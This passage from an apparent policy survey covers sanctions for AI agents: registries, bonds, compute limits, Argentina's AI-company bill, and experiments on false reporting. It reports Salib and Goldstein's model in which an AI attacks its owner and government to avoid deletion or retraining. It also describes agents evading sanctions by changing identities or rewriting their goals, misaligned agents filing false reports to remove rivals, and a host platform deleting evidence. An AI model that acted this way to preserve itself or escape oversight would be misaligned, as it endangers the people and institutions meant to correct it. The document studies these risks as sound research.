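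If the sister companies share the same goals, the law would have to punish the whole group, as with the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. Public records of ownership make that easier for A-corps than for the Marshall Islands companies, because an investigator could see that ten companies had the same owner. But the recorded owner might be a stand-in. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person who really controls it, but they admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as that person. They also don't know how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

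Closing a company has the same weakness as fining it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) regards the problem of switching off AI-run corporations as already solved, since governments can dissolve the corporations they create. That is true of each individual company, but dissolving one would not affect assets or an AI manager that had already moved elsewhere.

Hoel and Aguirre also point out that a human manager risks prison, whereas a machine corporation risks at most a fine or dissolution. The machine corporation is therefore more likely to break a rule when the gain and the chance of detection are the same. Their proposed register would give each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, that links it to a human supervisor. This is thin identity, which Arbel and colleagues also want. The two groups disagree over whether the law should also let AI systems run companies so that the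 systems have something the law can take away.

Legislators have begun to consider which agent a sanction should fall on. In Delaware, a draft bill has cleared a legislative subcommittee. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and be sued through its own legal entity, within a supervised trial. In Argentina, the government sent Congress a bill for automated companies in May 2026. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

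That liability is useful only to a victim who can work out which company to sue. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib complain that the Argentine bill requires a company to declare its automation in its name and charter but doesn't provide a registry of agents, keys or disclosure of the company's ultimate owners. An agent that causes harm without giving its company's name would be as hard to trace as it is without the bill.

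### Registering individuals or relationships

A register of agents needs a principle for deciding what each entry should refer to. Leibo and colleagues start from what they call addressability. A community can hold something responsible only if that thing has a stable name or location to which people can direct complaints and penalties. A company has its registered office, and an AI agent might have a cryptographic address or an entry with a trusted authority.

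A registration scheme can be based on individuals or on relationships. In an individual scheme, each agent has its own entry and record. In a relationship-based scheme, an agent's standing depends on its ties to others, such as those who vouch for it.

Individual registration is simpler and looks fairer, since only the offender's record suffers. But it works only if each entry corresponds to a separate agent and new entries are hard to obtain. If ten copies with the same goals register separately, they can have one break the rules and lose its standing while the other nine benefit. The "poisoned" agents at Hugging Face could have filled this role, since they believed they had no score left to lose.

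Relational registration makes new names less useful, because a stranger with a new identity has nobody to vouch for it, and anyone who did would risk their own standing. But a sanction that follows an agent's relationships is a collective punishment, since it also falls on others who did nothing wrong.

Whether a shared penalty deters cheating depends on how the members of the group are related. Suppose ten agents vouch for one another, one of them can gain $3,000 by cheating, and the group is certain to pay a $10,000 penalty in equal shares. If the agents are independent, the cheat pays $1,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead, while the other nine lose $9,000 between them. If all ten are copies that care only about their combined total, cheating loses them $10,000 for a gain of $3,000, so none of them has a reason to do it. The penalty therefore works best, and is hardest to call unjust, when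 the group is really one agent.

Independent agents can still make the arrangement work if they can control one another. The nine would spend up to $9,000 to prevent the breach, by watching the tenth or by withdrawing their support in advance. Medieval European towns relied on this. According to Greif, if a merchant failed to pay a debt abroad, the local court could seize the goods of any other merchant from his town, which gave the town a strong reason to make him pay. Greif thinks the system declined partly because towns grew larger and more varied, making it easier for merchants to lie about where they came from.

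Collective penalties can also lead a group to protect its offenders. After a breach, the nine innocent agents lose $9,000 if anyone finds out, so they have as much reason to hide it as they had to prevent it. They may also refuse to vouch for newcomers, which shuts out honest agents just as a long waiting period does. A register could reduce the unfairness by holding only closely connected agents responsible for one another. It could record which agents share a model, an operator or a memory, but the Istanbul and Copenhagen instances might share all three and still want different things.

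## Giving agents property and permissions that can be taken away

A register that identifies the right agent is little help if the agent has nothing that can be taken away. AI agents generally can't legally own anything, so a fine falls on whoever runs them. Several scholars have therefore considered giving agents something, such as money, computing time or a licence, that a court or marketplace could threaten to take away.

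### Why an AI with nothing to lose might attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026; first circulated in 2024) makes the most ambitious argument for giving agents property and permissions that can be taken away. The argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability that can predict what people will do and whose goals partly conflict with people's. Such a system might escape human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

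The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to delete or retrain the first one. The AI can foresee this, and can foresee that the police and the government would side with the company, so its safest course may be to disable all three first.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, AIs and humans. Each can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

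| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are invented, but their order follows from four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Every attack destroys something. Attacking is better than being attacked. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

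If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

Threatening the AIs with fines or criminal penalties would not change the result, because they already expect people to destroy them. Stigler saw the same problem in giving small thefts the maximum penalty.

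The argument assumes that good behaviour wouldn't save the AI. That is plausible if its owner already knows that their goals conflict. But an AI whose owner hasn't noticed the conflict may expect to run for months, and even without property, it would lose those months if it were caught breaking a rule.

### From promises to trade

One remedy is to promise AIs that nobody will delete them, which Salib and Goldstein model as a legal right that makes life better for AIs that obey. In their model, humans still exploit the AIs, but the payoffs become 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for the humans, and neither side has an incentive to attack.

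This no longer works if the assumptions change slightly. Suppose a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone, but there is only 3,999 to share. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything it gives the AIs comes from the humans' share.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side would do better by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an honest trade is worth 3 to each side, and that cheating is worth 5 without a court but only 2 when a court can enforce the deal.

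A contract between humans and AIs not to go to war would be useless, since the winner could destroy the court. But the two sides can repeat small trades, and after 1,667 of them each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. To trade this way, AIs need the rights to make contracts, own what they earn, and sue people who damage them or their property.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value of later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But even an endless series of trades can be worth too little to prevent an attack. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth d times the one before, the series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds the required 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If both sides value next year at 90% of this year, a hundred trades a year would be worth about 2,850 in total, which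 is not enough, while a thousand a year would be worth about 28,500. An AI that expects a newer version to replace it within months would discount the future much more heavily.

Even if trade is valuable enough, peace is not guaranteed, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to signal that humans intend to trade. Humans must also continue to have something to sell, whether resources or work that AIs would rather not spend their own time on.

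Once an AI has a future worth protecting, the law can threaten that future. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts should recognise an AI's contracts and property only as long as it doesn't use its wealth to become better at harming people. The sanction for doing so would be the loss of its contract and property rights.

### The peculium

Roman law offers an older and more modest way to attach money to an agent that can't own it. A slave couldn't own property, but his master could let him run a business with a separate fund called a peculium. If the business failed to pay a debt, the creditor could sue the master, but usually for no more than the fund was worth. A master who had ordered the deal was liable for the whole debt.

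The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo suggested a digital peculium in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), a fund that an owner would set aside to cover a robot's contracts. People who dealt with the robot would know how much they could recover, and the owner would know the most he could lose.

Masters often let slaves buy their freedom with a peculium, which gave the slaves a reason to be careful. An AI agent has a similar reason only if the fund helps it achieve its goals, for example by paying for its tools. The arrangement also tempts the owner to withdraw money to cheat creditors. Roman masters legally owned the peculium and could take it back, so courts added back whatever a master had removed for that purpose, and a digital version would need the same rule.

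The peculium covered contracts, but if a slave stole something or injured somebody, the master had to pay the damages or hand over the slave. Handing over an AI agent would achieve very little if the agent can copy itself.

### Compulsory capital

Some agents have no owner anyone can find. The owner may have died, live beyond the reach of the courts or be hiding behind a shell company. In August 2026 Cowen and Pearson asked, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, whether the law should require such agents to hold their own money. They offer the idea as a thought experiment, not a recommendation.

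One proposal for giving agents property they can lose is modeled on banking. Governments require banks to hold capital so that shareholders lose money first when a loan goes bad, which makes the bank more careful. The same approach can work on an agent only if the agent keeps the same identity over time, has a use for money, and holds money that a court can seize.

Nobody knows how much capital to require. Requiring too little leaves the agent unable to pay court judgments against it, and requiring too much drives business elsewhere. Cowen and Pearson point out that if American banks had to hold 80% capital, a lot of lending would move to less regulated firms. Capital rules can also miss risks that don't appear in the accounts, as they did before the financial crisis of 2008. An agent with $10,000 in the bank might look safe while owing refunds to a thousand customers.

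Requiring an agent to show capital before it can register also creates a problem, because the agent has to borrow or earn the money while unregistered, in the markets that registration is meant to replace.

An insured agent doesn't need to hold enough property to cover a large loss, much as drivers buy cover instead of saving enough to pay for a five-car crash. The insurer would study an agent's logs and test results and charge risky agents more. But premiums rise with a bad record, so an agent could avoid the higher premium if it can abandon its old identity. Agents with good cover may also take less care, as people sometimes do.

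### Bonds

When an agent has posted a bond, the enforcer already holds the money, so it doesn't have to sue anyone, find a bank account or worry that the agent will spend its capital before a judgment.

The legal scholar Eric Alston proposes a detailed version of this idea in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (Solum 2026). Each agent would need a credential to take part in a market, and would have to post a bond to get one. The marketplace would hold the money and have first claim on it. If a defined event occurred, the agent would automatically forfeit the bond, and the marketplace could use the same credential to exclude it.

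Alston mainly considers two kinds of case. In one, the person behind the agent is anonymous, has no assets or lives out of reach. In the other, many agents that are harmless on their own cause damage together. The second kind is harder to write rules for. Somebody has to decide in advance whose bonds will be used to pay for the damage if, for example, a thousand trading agents each sell a few shares and the market crashes.

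Similar arrangements already exist. Payment companies often withhold part of a merchant's takings for several months, and drop merchants whose customers dispute too many charges. On Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, anyone who wants to help confirm transactions must deposit at least 32 ether. The software destroys part of the deposit if they sign two conflicting records, and destroys more if many others do the same around the same time. This larger penalty for simultaneous violations might suit copies of one model, which are likely to misbehave together.

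To see how large a bond should be, suppose an agent can gain $1,000 from a false listing and the marketplace detects 25% of false listings. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, Becker's formula puts the bond at more than $1,000 ÷ 25%, or $4,000. If the marketplace also makes the agent return the gain, the agent profits only in the 75% of cases that go undetected, so a bond of B deters it when:

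25% × B > 75% × $1,000

A bond of more than $3,000 is then enough.

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if the agent keeps the gain | Bond needed if it returns the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than $2,000 | More than $1,000 |
| 25% | More than $4,000 | More than $3,000 |
| 10% | More than $10,000 | More than $9,000 |
| 1% | More than $100,000 | More than $99,000 |

Recovering the gain always lowers the bond by $1,000. This halves the bond when the chance of detection is 50%, but makes almost no difference when the chance is 1%.

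These figures are for a single breach. An agent could post ten false listings before the marketplace checked the first, and make $10,000. The marketplace would have about a 94% chance of catching at least one, but it could take the $4,000 bond only once, so the agent's expected loss would be less than $3,800. To deter this, the marketplace would need to require a separate bond for each open listing or limit how many an agent can have.

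Large bonds are expensive for honest agents too. At 5% interest, tying up $4,000 costs $200 a year, which could keep a small trader out of the market.

Alston deliberately doesn't propose an ideal bond, because any penalty rule is something an agent can optimise around, and he expects agents to adapt faster and more completely than people usually do. For example, if a marketplace takes the bond after three complaints in a month, an agent may learn to stop at two. He thinks different markets should keep different rules and people should retain some discretion.

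### Who loses the bond

Alston argues that a bond influences an agent more directly than a lawsuit does because the penalty is immediate, fixed in advance and paid from resources the agent controls. Whether the agent controls those resources depends on who posted the bond.

Suppose an agent with a working budget of $10,000 forfeits its $4,000 bond and needs a new one before it can trade again.

| Who pays for the new bond | Agent's budget afterwards |
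|---|---|
| The agent, from its budget | $6,000 |
| The operator, as an extra expense | $10,000 |
| The operator, who then cuts the agent's budget by the same amount | $6,000 |
| An insurer | $10,000, less any rise in premiums |

In the second case, the operator bears the financial loss. The agent loses only the time it spends waiting for the new bond, so if it cares only about its task, the threat of losing the bond hardly affects it. The bond can still influence the agent's behavior through the operator, who may rewrite its instructions or switch to a better-behaved model. An operator who keeps the profit from false listings will compare that profit with the bond, just as a calculating agent would.

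Cutting the agent's budget passes the loss on, but even this deters the agent only if it needs the missing $4,000.

### Computing power

A marketplace or a court could take computing time instead of money. Suppose an agent rents enough computing power to process 100 orders an hour. After a breach, the provider limits it to 50 an hour for two days. This penalty works even if the agent has no bank account. It can also take effect while the agent is still working on the task, when many fines would arrive too late. The operator loses too, because its orders take longer.

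Cowen and Pearson see computing power as the most promising place to enforce registration, because no agent can run without it. Providers would have to check an agent's credential before renting computing power to it. Cowen and Pearson also imagine an agent that wants only to read Proust. It has little use for money except to buy computing time, so a fine would reduce how much it could read.

The check misses agents that run on privately owned machines, and small providers in other countries may not perform it. Taking all of an agent's computing power amounts to shutting it down, so a provider that wants to deter further breaches should leave the agent some that can still be taken away.

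### Registration that can be revoked

A licence is valuable to an agent only if the agent can do less without one. Cowen and Pearson, borrowing an idea from Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, compare unregistered agents to ships that fly no country's flag, which are open to suspicion simply because they are stateless. Any law-abiding business could refuse to serve an agent that couldn't show a registration.

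Suppose an agent earns $100 a week while registered, but could earn only $30 a week without registration, from businesses that don't check for it. Revoking its registration then costs it $70 a week. As more businesses check, the agent could earn less without registration, so the threat of revoking it becomes stronger. Cowen and Pearson suggest holding businesses liable for the conduct of unregistered agents they deal with, which would give them a reason to check.

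Revocation is all or nothing, but a trust score can fall gradually. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple one in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002):

score = (honest deals + 1) / (all deals + 2)

A newcomer starts with a score of 50%, and an agent with 98 honest deals and no frauds has a score of 99%. If a marketplace admits agents with scores of at least 90%, the second agent can commit ten frauds and stay in, since its score is then 99/110, or exactly 90%. A good record therefore gives an agent something to lose, but it also lets the agent commit some frauds without being excluded.

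The agent could also build its score on $1 sales and then cheat on a $10,000 one. Counting dollars instead of deals would stop it from doing this twice, because a single $10,000 fraud after $98 of honest sales would lower the score to about 1%. To prevent the first fraud, the marketplace would have to limit deal size according to the agent's score.

Many platforms use a ladder of penalties, such as a warning, a small fine, a week's suspension and then a ban. For AI agents, a warning gives the operator a chance to correct bad instructions before anyone suffers a serious loss. Because the penalties escalate, an agent that has been fined still has a reason to avoid suspension. A period of good behaviour can move the agent back down the ladder, as it did for companies in the simulated market of *Institutional AI*.

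However, the first step of a ladder of sanctions, a warning, barely penalizes an agent. An agent that plans to leave soon can ignore it, and one with ten names can collect ten warnings before it pays a fine. A marketplace that uses a ladder therefore needs to make new names expensive or put linked agents on the same step.

None of these penalties deters an agent that keeps no memory between sessions, because it starts every session with the same instructions, whatever its score. A suspension still protects customers by stopping the agent from working, and it may persuade the operator to make changes. To deter the agent itself, the marketplace would have to tell it, at the start of every session, its score and what it could lose, and the loss would have to affect its current job.

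### Agents outside the system

A dishonest agent can decline to register. Cowen and Pearson accept that it could run on private hardware, steal credentials, keep its money in cryptocurrency or pay a person to open an account for it. They conclude that registration would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

In a reply to their essay, Broughel describes the scheme as an admission fee to the legitimate economy. The law places demands only on the companies that sell the agent computing power or move its money. He compares this with the rules that make banks check their customers' identities. Criminals get round those rules, but people don't generally see that as a reason to drop them.

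Broughel also suggests a tiny fee on each transaction an agent makes, which could discourage abuse that depends on huge volumes without anyone having to identify bad agents. A penny charge on each email would have ended spam, since spammers send millions of messages, but nobody was in a position to collect it. Agents' transactions, however, already pass through companies that send bills.

The fee would do little about one large theft, and Broughel agrees that agents with no need for lawful services would be mostly out of reach. This problem grows with the number of such agents. Even secret wealth has limited uses if sellers of computers and electricity want ordinary money, because the agent has to exchange its own currency somewhere.

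An agent might also protect itself by changing what it wants. Cowen and Pearson imagine one that rewrites its own instructions to say that fines should not influence it. It might end up poorer, but nobody could control it with money. They doubt that this would be easy for an agent whose goals require resources.

### Wealth as power

An agent given property that can be taken away as punishment could also use it to buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Cowen and Pearson worry even more about the population of agents than about any one agent, because the agents that want money most will tend to end up with most of it. Honest agents might then have to copy ruthless ones to keep up.

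Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI's ability to win a war matters less than whether winning would be worth more than continued trade. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get 40% on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

This reply is less comforting if the AIs grow stronger. If wealth raised the AIs' chance of winning a war to 90%, they would expect to end up with 72% of all resources and people would expect 8%. Both sides would still do better with a peaceful split, but it would leave people with 28% at most. Property might therefore deter AIs from attacking even as people's share steadily shrank.

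Salib and Goldstein would limit this risk by withholding other rights. AIs would have no general right to copy themselves, because their numbers could soon exceed the human population, and no broad right to privacy, because privacy would let them develop new abilities in secret. An AI company could still grow very rich under both restrictions.

### Agents that face ruin

Penalties are most dangerous when an agent is about to lose everything. An agent that knows it will lose its $4,000 bond and its registration tomorrow risks nothing by committing another fraud today. The "poisoned" agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned similarly about their scores.

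Cowen and Pearson think an agent "sentenced to death" would be even more dangerous, because it would have every reason to gather resources and no reason to cooperate. Repeated shutdowns could also favor any agents that are better at avoiding them, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria, because those agents would be left to copy themselves.

They prefer fines because an agent that pays a fine still has a future in the system, but this is true only if the fine leaves the agent enough to continue. A marketplace could take a third of the bond for a first breach and let the agent earn it back. If it has to impose a complete ban, it can cut off the agent's access before announcing the decision, so that the agent has no time to act before the ban takes effect. No marketplace can do this to an agent that runs on its own hardware.

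### Argentina's bill for automated companies

Argentina's bill of May 2026 would let AI-run businesses hold property in their own name, and would replace the country's 1972 companies law. According to Convergencia Latina, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, described two new forms of company to the Senate. An automated company is a corporation that software or robots manage. A decentralised autonomous company is run by AI and can hire people for particular tasks. He said the government didn't know whether the idea would work, but that it was worth trying.

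The bill has moved slowly. Sturzenegger defended it before Senate committees in June (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The debate then stalled until the government's senators revived it on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Beraza (2026) reported on 29 August in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that Senator Patricia Bullrich was trying to get the bill moving and the government was negotiating changes to win the votes it needed.

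The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued against the plan in the *Financial Times* in June, under the headline "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*). He described future companies that could own assets, go to court and give money to political campaigns. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes his main objection, that it is unclear what sanctions could restrain an AI chief executive. It can't go to prison, and he thought it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for such a company.

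President Javier Milei replied in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, there is more reason to give them assets that victims can claim. He also accused Harari of contradicting himself, arguing that if an AI fears bankruptcy as a person fears death, it has more at stake than a human executive and should be more careful to obey the law.

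Both could be right at different times. Fear of bankruptcy may well make a company cautious while it is solvent and has broken no rules. Once it has done something that will bankrupt it if anyone finds out, the same fear gives it a reason to lie or hide its money. Milei's argument is stronger on compensation, but victims can claim only what the company still owns. His argument about fear also assumes that the AI can't go on to manage another company.

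The bill relies less on bankruptcy to deter the AI than Milei's answer does. Stanciuc notes that a director who sets up or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does, and that companies covered by money-laundering rules would need a human compliance officer. The human promoter of the most autonomous kind of company has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, so this liability might not cover harm the company causes years later.

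## False accusations and dishonest enforcers

A marketplace that can take an agent's bond or registration can do so even when the agent has done nothing wrong. This is unfair to whoever bears the loss, and it weakens deterrence, because a penalty gives an agent a reason to obey only if obeying makes the penalty less likely.

### How false convictions weaken a penalty

The calculations so far assumed that an agent that obeys pays nothing. Suppose instead that an enforcer fines violators with probability p, but also fines innocent agents with probability e, by mistake or because somebody framed them. An agent that breaks the rule then raises its chance of a fine only from e to p. A fine of F deters it when:

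(p − e) × F > gain from the breach

In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) give an example in which offenders face an expected fine of $1,000. Innocent people also expect to lose $200, because corrupt officers may frame them or extort money from them. Committing the offence therefore adds only $800 to a person's expected loss.

In the earlier false-listing example, the agent gains $1,000 and the marketplace catches 25% of false listings. The fine needed to deter the agent rises quickly if the marketplace also fines honest sellers.

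| Chance of fining an honest agent | Extra chance of a fine from cheating | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | More than $4,000 |
| 5% | 20% | More than $5,000 |
| 15% | 10% | More than $10,000 |
| 20% | 5% | More than $20,000 |
| 25% | 0% | No fine works |

A fine of just over $10,000 would restore deterrence in the third row, but an honest agent would then expect to lose $1,500 on every listing and would probably leave the market.

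Human courts also convict innocent people. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, cites estimates of the wrongful conviction rate that range from 0.016% to 15%. Sarel also found that Americans who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts, probably because judges reduce the sentence when they doubt a defendant's guilt. A marketplace could similarly impose smaller penalties when the evidence is weak. But an innocent defendant whom somebody has framed well would then receive a heavier penalty, because the evidence would look especially strong.

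Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how failing to punish the guilty and punishing the innocent affected theft among 48 students in Milan. Each student had 10 euros and could take another 10 from a stranger. A thief kept the money but risked a 10-euro fine. When the fine hit every thief and nobody else, 29.2% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When the fine hit every thief but also half the honest students, 86.5% stole. In the last two cases, stealing paid 5 euros more on average than honesty.

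A second experiment with different students showed a wider gap, 75.0% against 91.7%. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute it to caution about money, because a wrongful fine took an honest player's last 10 euros. For an agent that cares only about the average, the two mistakes do equal damage.

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questioned whether false convictions always weaken deterrence. As Rizzolli and Stanca summarise the argument, mistakes about who committed a crime don't weaken deterrence. A man may be blamed for somebody else's burglary whether or not he commits one himself, so the risk doesn't affect his decision to commit one. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that this holds only in very limited circumstances.

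False reports from rivals can fit Lando's argument, because a rival may accuse an agent whether or not it cheats. If the penalty is a fine, an agent can pay one for a false charge and another for a true one, so false charges don't change how much cheating adds to the fines it expects. But an agent can lose its place in a market only once. Suppose rivals get 60% of all agents removed with false reports, and the marketplace then catches and removes 25% of the remaining cheats. An honest agent has a 40% chance of staying, and a cheat has a 30% chance. Cheating therefore adds only 10 percentage points to the risk of removal, compared with 25 if there were no false reports.

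### Agents that report their rivals

Language models will make false reports of this kind without being told to. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put agents into three simulated environments for 15 rounds each. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on a social network, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and a panel of users chose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished in one lake, whose stock grew back unless they took too much.

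The written rules in each environment were based on real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising. Agents could report one another, and any report removed its target immediately. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half the agents in each run were misaligned, which here means inclined to break the rules. Ye and Steinhardt produced them by training a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code. They trained the other half on good advice and secure code. Neither set of training data involved advertising, fishing or reports.

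The misaligned agents broke the rules more often, and they also filed many more false reports on the social network and among the chatbots. One wrote that it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Compliant agents left these two environments about as fast as violators did, so obeying the rules gave almost no protection. This resembles the antisocial punishment in some of the human public goods games, but here the accusers had something to gain.

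In the fishery, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate, and violators left faster than compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt think the reports were accurate because fishers had different reasons to report than advertisers did. An advertiser gains votes when any rival disappears, honest or not, but a fisher loses future catches when somebody else overfishes, so even a selfish fisher wants to get rid of the overfishers in particular.

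This pattern suggests that the agents were choosing their targets rather than reporting at random. The evidence is clearer for the social network than for the chatbots. Chatbots rarely filed reports in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them to think about their leaderboard rank and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. That instruction may have led the chatbots to connect the two. The count of false reports is also approximate, because the model that judged who had broken the rules missed a fifth to a quarter of the violators that a stronger judge found. But neither problem explains why misaligned agents filed more false reports than compliant agents in the same environment. Agents built on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

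Ye and Steinhardt also created misaligned agents using instructions alone. Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the specially trained ones, even though their instructions didn't mention reports. Within three rounds, they had got most of the agents removed, including many other misaligned ones.

Polinsky and Shavell had predicted something similar for police officers. Paying officers for each violation they report makes them less willing to take bribes, but gives them a reason to frame people. The platform in these experiments paid nothing for reports, but removing a competitor was itself a reward.

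### A reliability score for accusers

One remedy for false accusations is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model examine the target's recent actions, and removed the target only if the model found a clear violation. This helped in every setting, but false accusers went unpunished and could try again in the next round. A harsher rule removed any accuser whose report the checker rejected, but it also punished honest agents when they or the checker made a mistake.

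Their preferred design gives each agent a reliability score, which works as follows.

1. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3.
2. When it reports another agent, the platform adds the accuser's score to the target's suspicion total.
3. Once the total reaches 2/3, the checker examines the target, and the platform removes the target if there is a clear violation.
4. The platform then updates the score of every agent whose report contributed, and sets the suspicion total back to zero.

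The score is similar to the trust score that Jøsang and Ismail proposed for sellers:

score = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty points)

In a simple version, each false report adds one penalty point. In the escalating version, the first adds three points, the second six and the third nine. An agent that has filed only false reports would have these scores:

| False reports | Simple score | Escalating score | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3 (escalating) |
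|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/21 | 36 |

A newcomer's report is enough to start a check. Under the escalating version, once an agent has made one false report, its next report starts a check only if the target is already under suspicion.

The escalation is meant to stop agents from mixing false reports with true ones. An agent that files 300 reports, with the true ones first, can include 100 false ones without its score falling below 2/3 under the simple version, but only nine under the escalating version.

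The next table compares the rules when the misaligned agents were the specially trained ones. A value of 1 means the platform was no better than chance at telling violators from compliant agents, and higher values are better.

| Rule | Social network | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
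| Simple score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent. At its best, the new design removed half as many compliant agents as the original rule while catching the same share of violators. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also needed fewer checks than checking every report would.

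The escalating score did much worse than the harsh rule against agents explicitly told to misuse reports. Among the chatbots, the harsh rule got 6.83 and the escalating score got only 1.83. These agents file so many false reports that a rule removing false accusers removes most of them, whereas the escalating score only causes their reports to be ignored.

Deterrence probably explains little of the improvement. The platform never told agents whether their reports had passed the check, so they could not learn that false reports were penalized. The score works mainly by incapacitation, because an unreliable accuser can no longer start a check. Ye and Steinhardt measured whether the platform removed the right agents, but did not test whether the threat of removal made agents behave better.

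Escalation could also silence honest agents in the long run, because old mistakes never expire. An agent that is right in 95% of its reports has a score of about 0.68 after 100 reports, just above 2/3. After 200 reports, its score is about 0.54, and it keeps falling. Runs of 15 rounds were too short for this to matter much, but a marketplace that operates for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

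An accuser that can take a new name immediately returns to the starting score of 2/3. A marketplace could start newcomers lower, but then an honest newcomer's report alone could not trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that agents might also coordinate their reports, adapt to the score or learn to fool the checker.

Agents resisted false accusations better in another experiment, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where they read public gossip before deciding whether to cooperate with one another. Two attackers always refused to cooperate, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. Most models compared the reports, discounted the false ones and stopped cooperating with the attackers. But there were only two attackers, and their lies couldn't get anyone removed. Each agent decided for itself whether to cooperate with another, and could change its decision later.

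### A dishonest host

A reliability score is useless if the platform that keeps it is dishonest. Corrupt enforcers can weaken a penalty even if they never impose it on the innocent. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11%, so breaking the law should cost $1,100 on average. Officers instead take a $7,000 bribe from each offender they catch. They also have a 3.3% chance of being able to frame an innocent person, and when they can, they take $7,000 not to. The offender now expects to pay $770 and the innocent person $231, so breaking the law costs only $539 more than obeying it. A few of Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned fishers similarly threatened to report competitors to gain leverage over them.

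*Guardrails Between Agents* tests this problem with AI agents in a simulated town. In the three studies already described, one honest program judged every report. In Study 4, the ten agents belonged to three organisations. One of these, the host, ran the platform, kept the only log, blocked crimes and ruled on complaints. Its agents included Anchor, the persistent offender.

In five runs with an honest host, nobody committed a crime. The researchers then programmed the host to cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes and deleting the evidence. Every four game hours, one of its agents also falsely accused a member of another organisation of intimidation.

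| Platform | Crimes | False reports upheld | Genuine complaints upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest host | 71 | 55 of 55 | 0 of 42 |
| Shared record, same cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 | No crimes to report |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against its own organisation. Members of that organisation filed 15 of the 42 complaints. Every sanction fell on an innocent agent, so agents were more likely to be sanctioned for obeying the rules than for breaking them.

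With the shared record, each organisation kept its own copy of the log. An action took effect only if every organisation except the one responsible accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's agreed. The host could therefore no longer approve its own agents' crimes or convict other organisations' agents by itself.

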